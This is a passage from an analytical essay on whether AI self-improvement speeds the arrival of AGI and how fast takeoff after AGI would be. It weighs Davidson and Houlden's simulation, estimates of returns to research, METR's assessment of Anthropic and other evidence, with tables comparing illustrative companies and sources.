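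Generation time could also limit a more modest takeoff. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, software at first doubles about every 11 days. A three-month training run would have to incorporate eight doublings at once, and the company would spend most of that time using outdated AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden also tested a version of the model in which the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, which requires one extra doubling each time the pace doubles. This hardly changed the results. But the version assumes that training can keep getting shorter, so the test doesn't cover a case where runs can't go below, say, a month.

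### Does progress before AGI predict takeoff?

Strong feedback before AGI makes a fast takeoff more likely. If progress is already sustaining its own acceleration while people still do enough of the research that s is only 0.5, then r must be above 2. If r stayed at that level, full automation would roughly double the strength of the feedback.

But r may fall as software improves. Suppose it is 2.2 today and falls steadily to zero as software improves by another 11 powers of ten. It drops below 1 after 6 powers of ten. If AGI, demandingly defined, requires 7, self-improvement still brings it much sooner, but the acceleration from software has already ended when AGI arrives.

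Strong feedback before AGI can weaken the takeoff that follows. Davidson and Houlden note that if earlier AI has already sped up research tenfold, it will have found many of the easier improvements. Suppose AGI requires a millionfold increase in effective compute. Suppose also that software can improve by 12 powers of ten from today, and that r falls steadily from its current 1.7 to zero at that limit. If AI helps little, developers might reach AGI with a thousandfold increase in chips and a thousandfold improvement in software, and r is then about 1.3. If AI helps a great deal, AGI might arrive sooner, with only a tenfold increase in chips and a 100,000-fold improvement in software. Then r is just below 1, and there are only a hundredth as many chips to run AI researchers on as in the first case.

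These figures are invented, but the effect is a reason not to predict the speed of takeoff from early acceleration. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version of their simulation that starts from today's AI, when more of the easy improvements remain. They raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. Some of that rapid progress could come before full automation, so the higher figure does not mean that takeoff after AGI would be faster.

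Weak feedback before AGI doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either. The feedback may be weak because AI is doing little of the research, or because research itself has poor returns. The table shows two companies with equally weak feedback before full automation.

| | AI's weight in research effort (s) | Returns to research (r) | Feedback before full automation (r × s) | Feedback after full automation |
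|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Company B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At company A, the last human tasks were holding back a strong feedback loop, and progress accelerates once AI takes them over. At company B, progress jumps in speed with automation, then gradually slows. Knowing only that feedback was weak before AGI is not enough to distinguish the two companies. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled has the same limitation, because it does not separate r from s.

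### Which evidence bears on which question?

Much of the strongest evidence comes from companies where people still direct the research, and it mainly concerns whether AI will bring AGI sooner. The evidence on takeoff after AGI consists mostly of extrapolations from this human-directed research and of models whose inputs are partly guesses.

| Evidence | Does self-improvement bring AGI sooner? | How fast would takeoff after AGI be? |
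|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up progress, but from one company and partly redacted | Indirect, because people still made the most important contributions |
| Staff surveys and timed trials | Some evidence of faster work, though people tend to overestimate it | Almost none |
| Experiments with self-improving systems | AI finds real improvements where success is easy to check | Very little, since few experiments tested whether later improvers were better |
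| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | Feedback probably was not self-sustaining, but could still bring AGI sooner | Little, because full automation would greatly increase AI's share of the work |
| Estimates of r, including those of Ho and Whitfill | Some, but only together with an estimate of how much research AI can do | Central, but most intervals include values below 1 and the data come from human researchers |
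| Whitfill and Wu's study of compute | Limited while companies keep adding chips | Potentially decisive, but their two main estimates point in opposite directions |
| Gundlach and colleagues' study of scale | Limited while companies keep adding chips | A reason to expect a lower r if the supply of chips stops growing |
| Davidson and Houlden's simulation | None in its main version, which starts at full automation | Shows what a set of partly guessed inputs implies |
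| Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast | Some of the period it covers comes before AGI | Expert judgement with an extremely wide range |
| Ord's analysis of generation time | None | A strong argument against growth to infinity, but not against a very fast takeoff |
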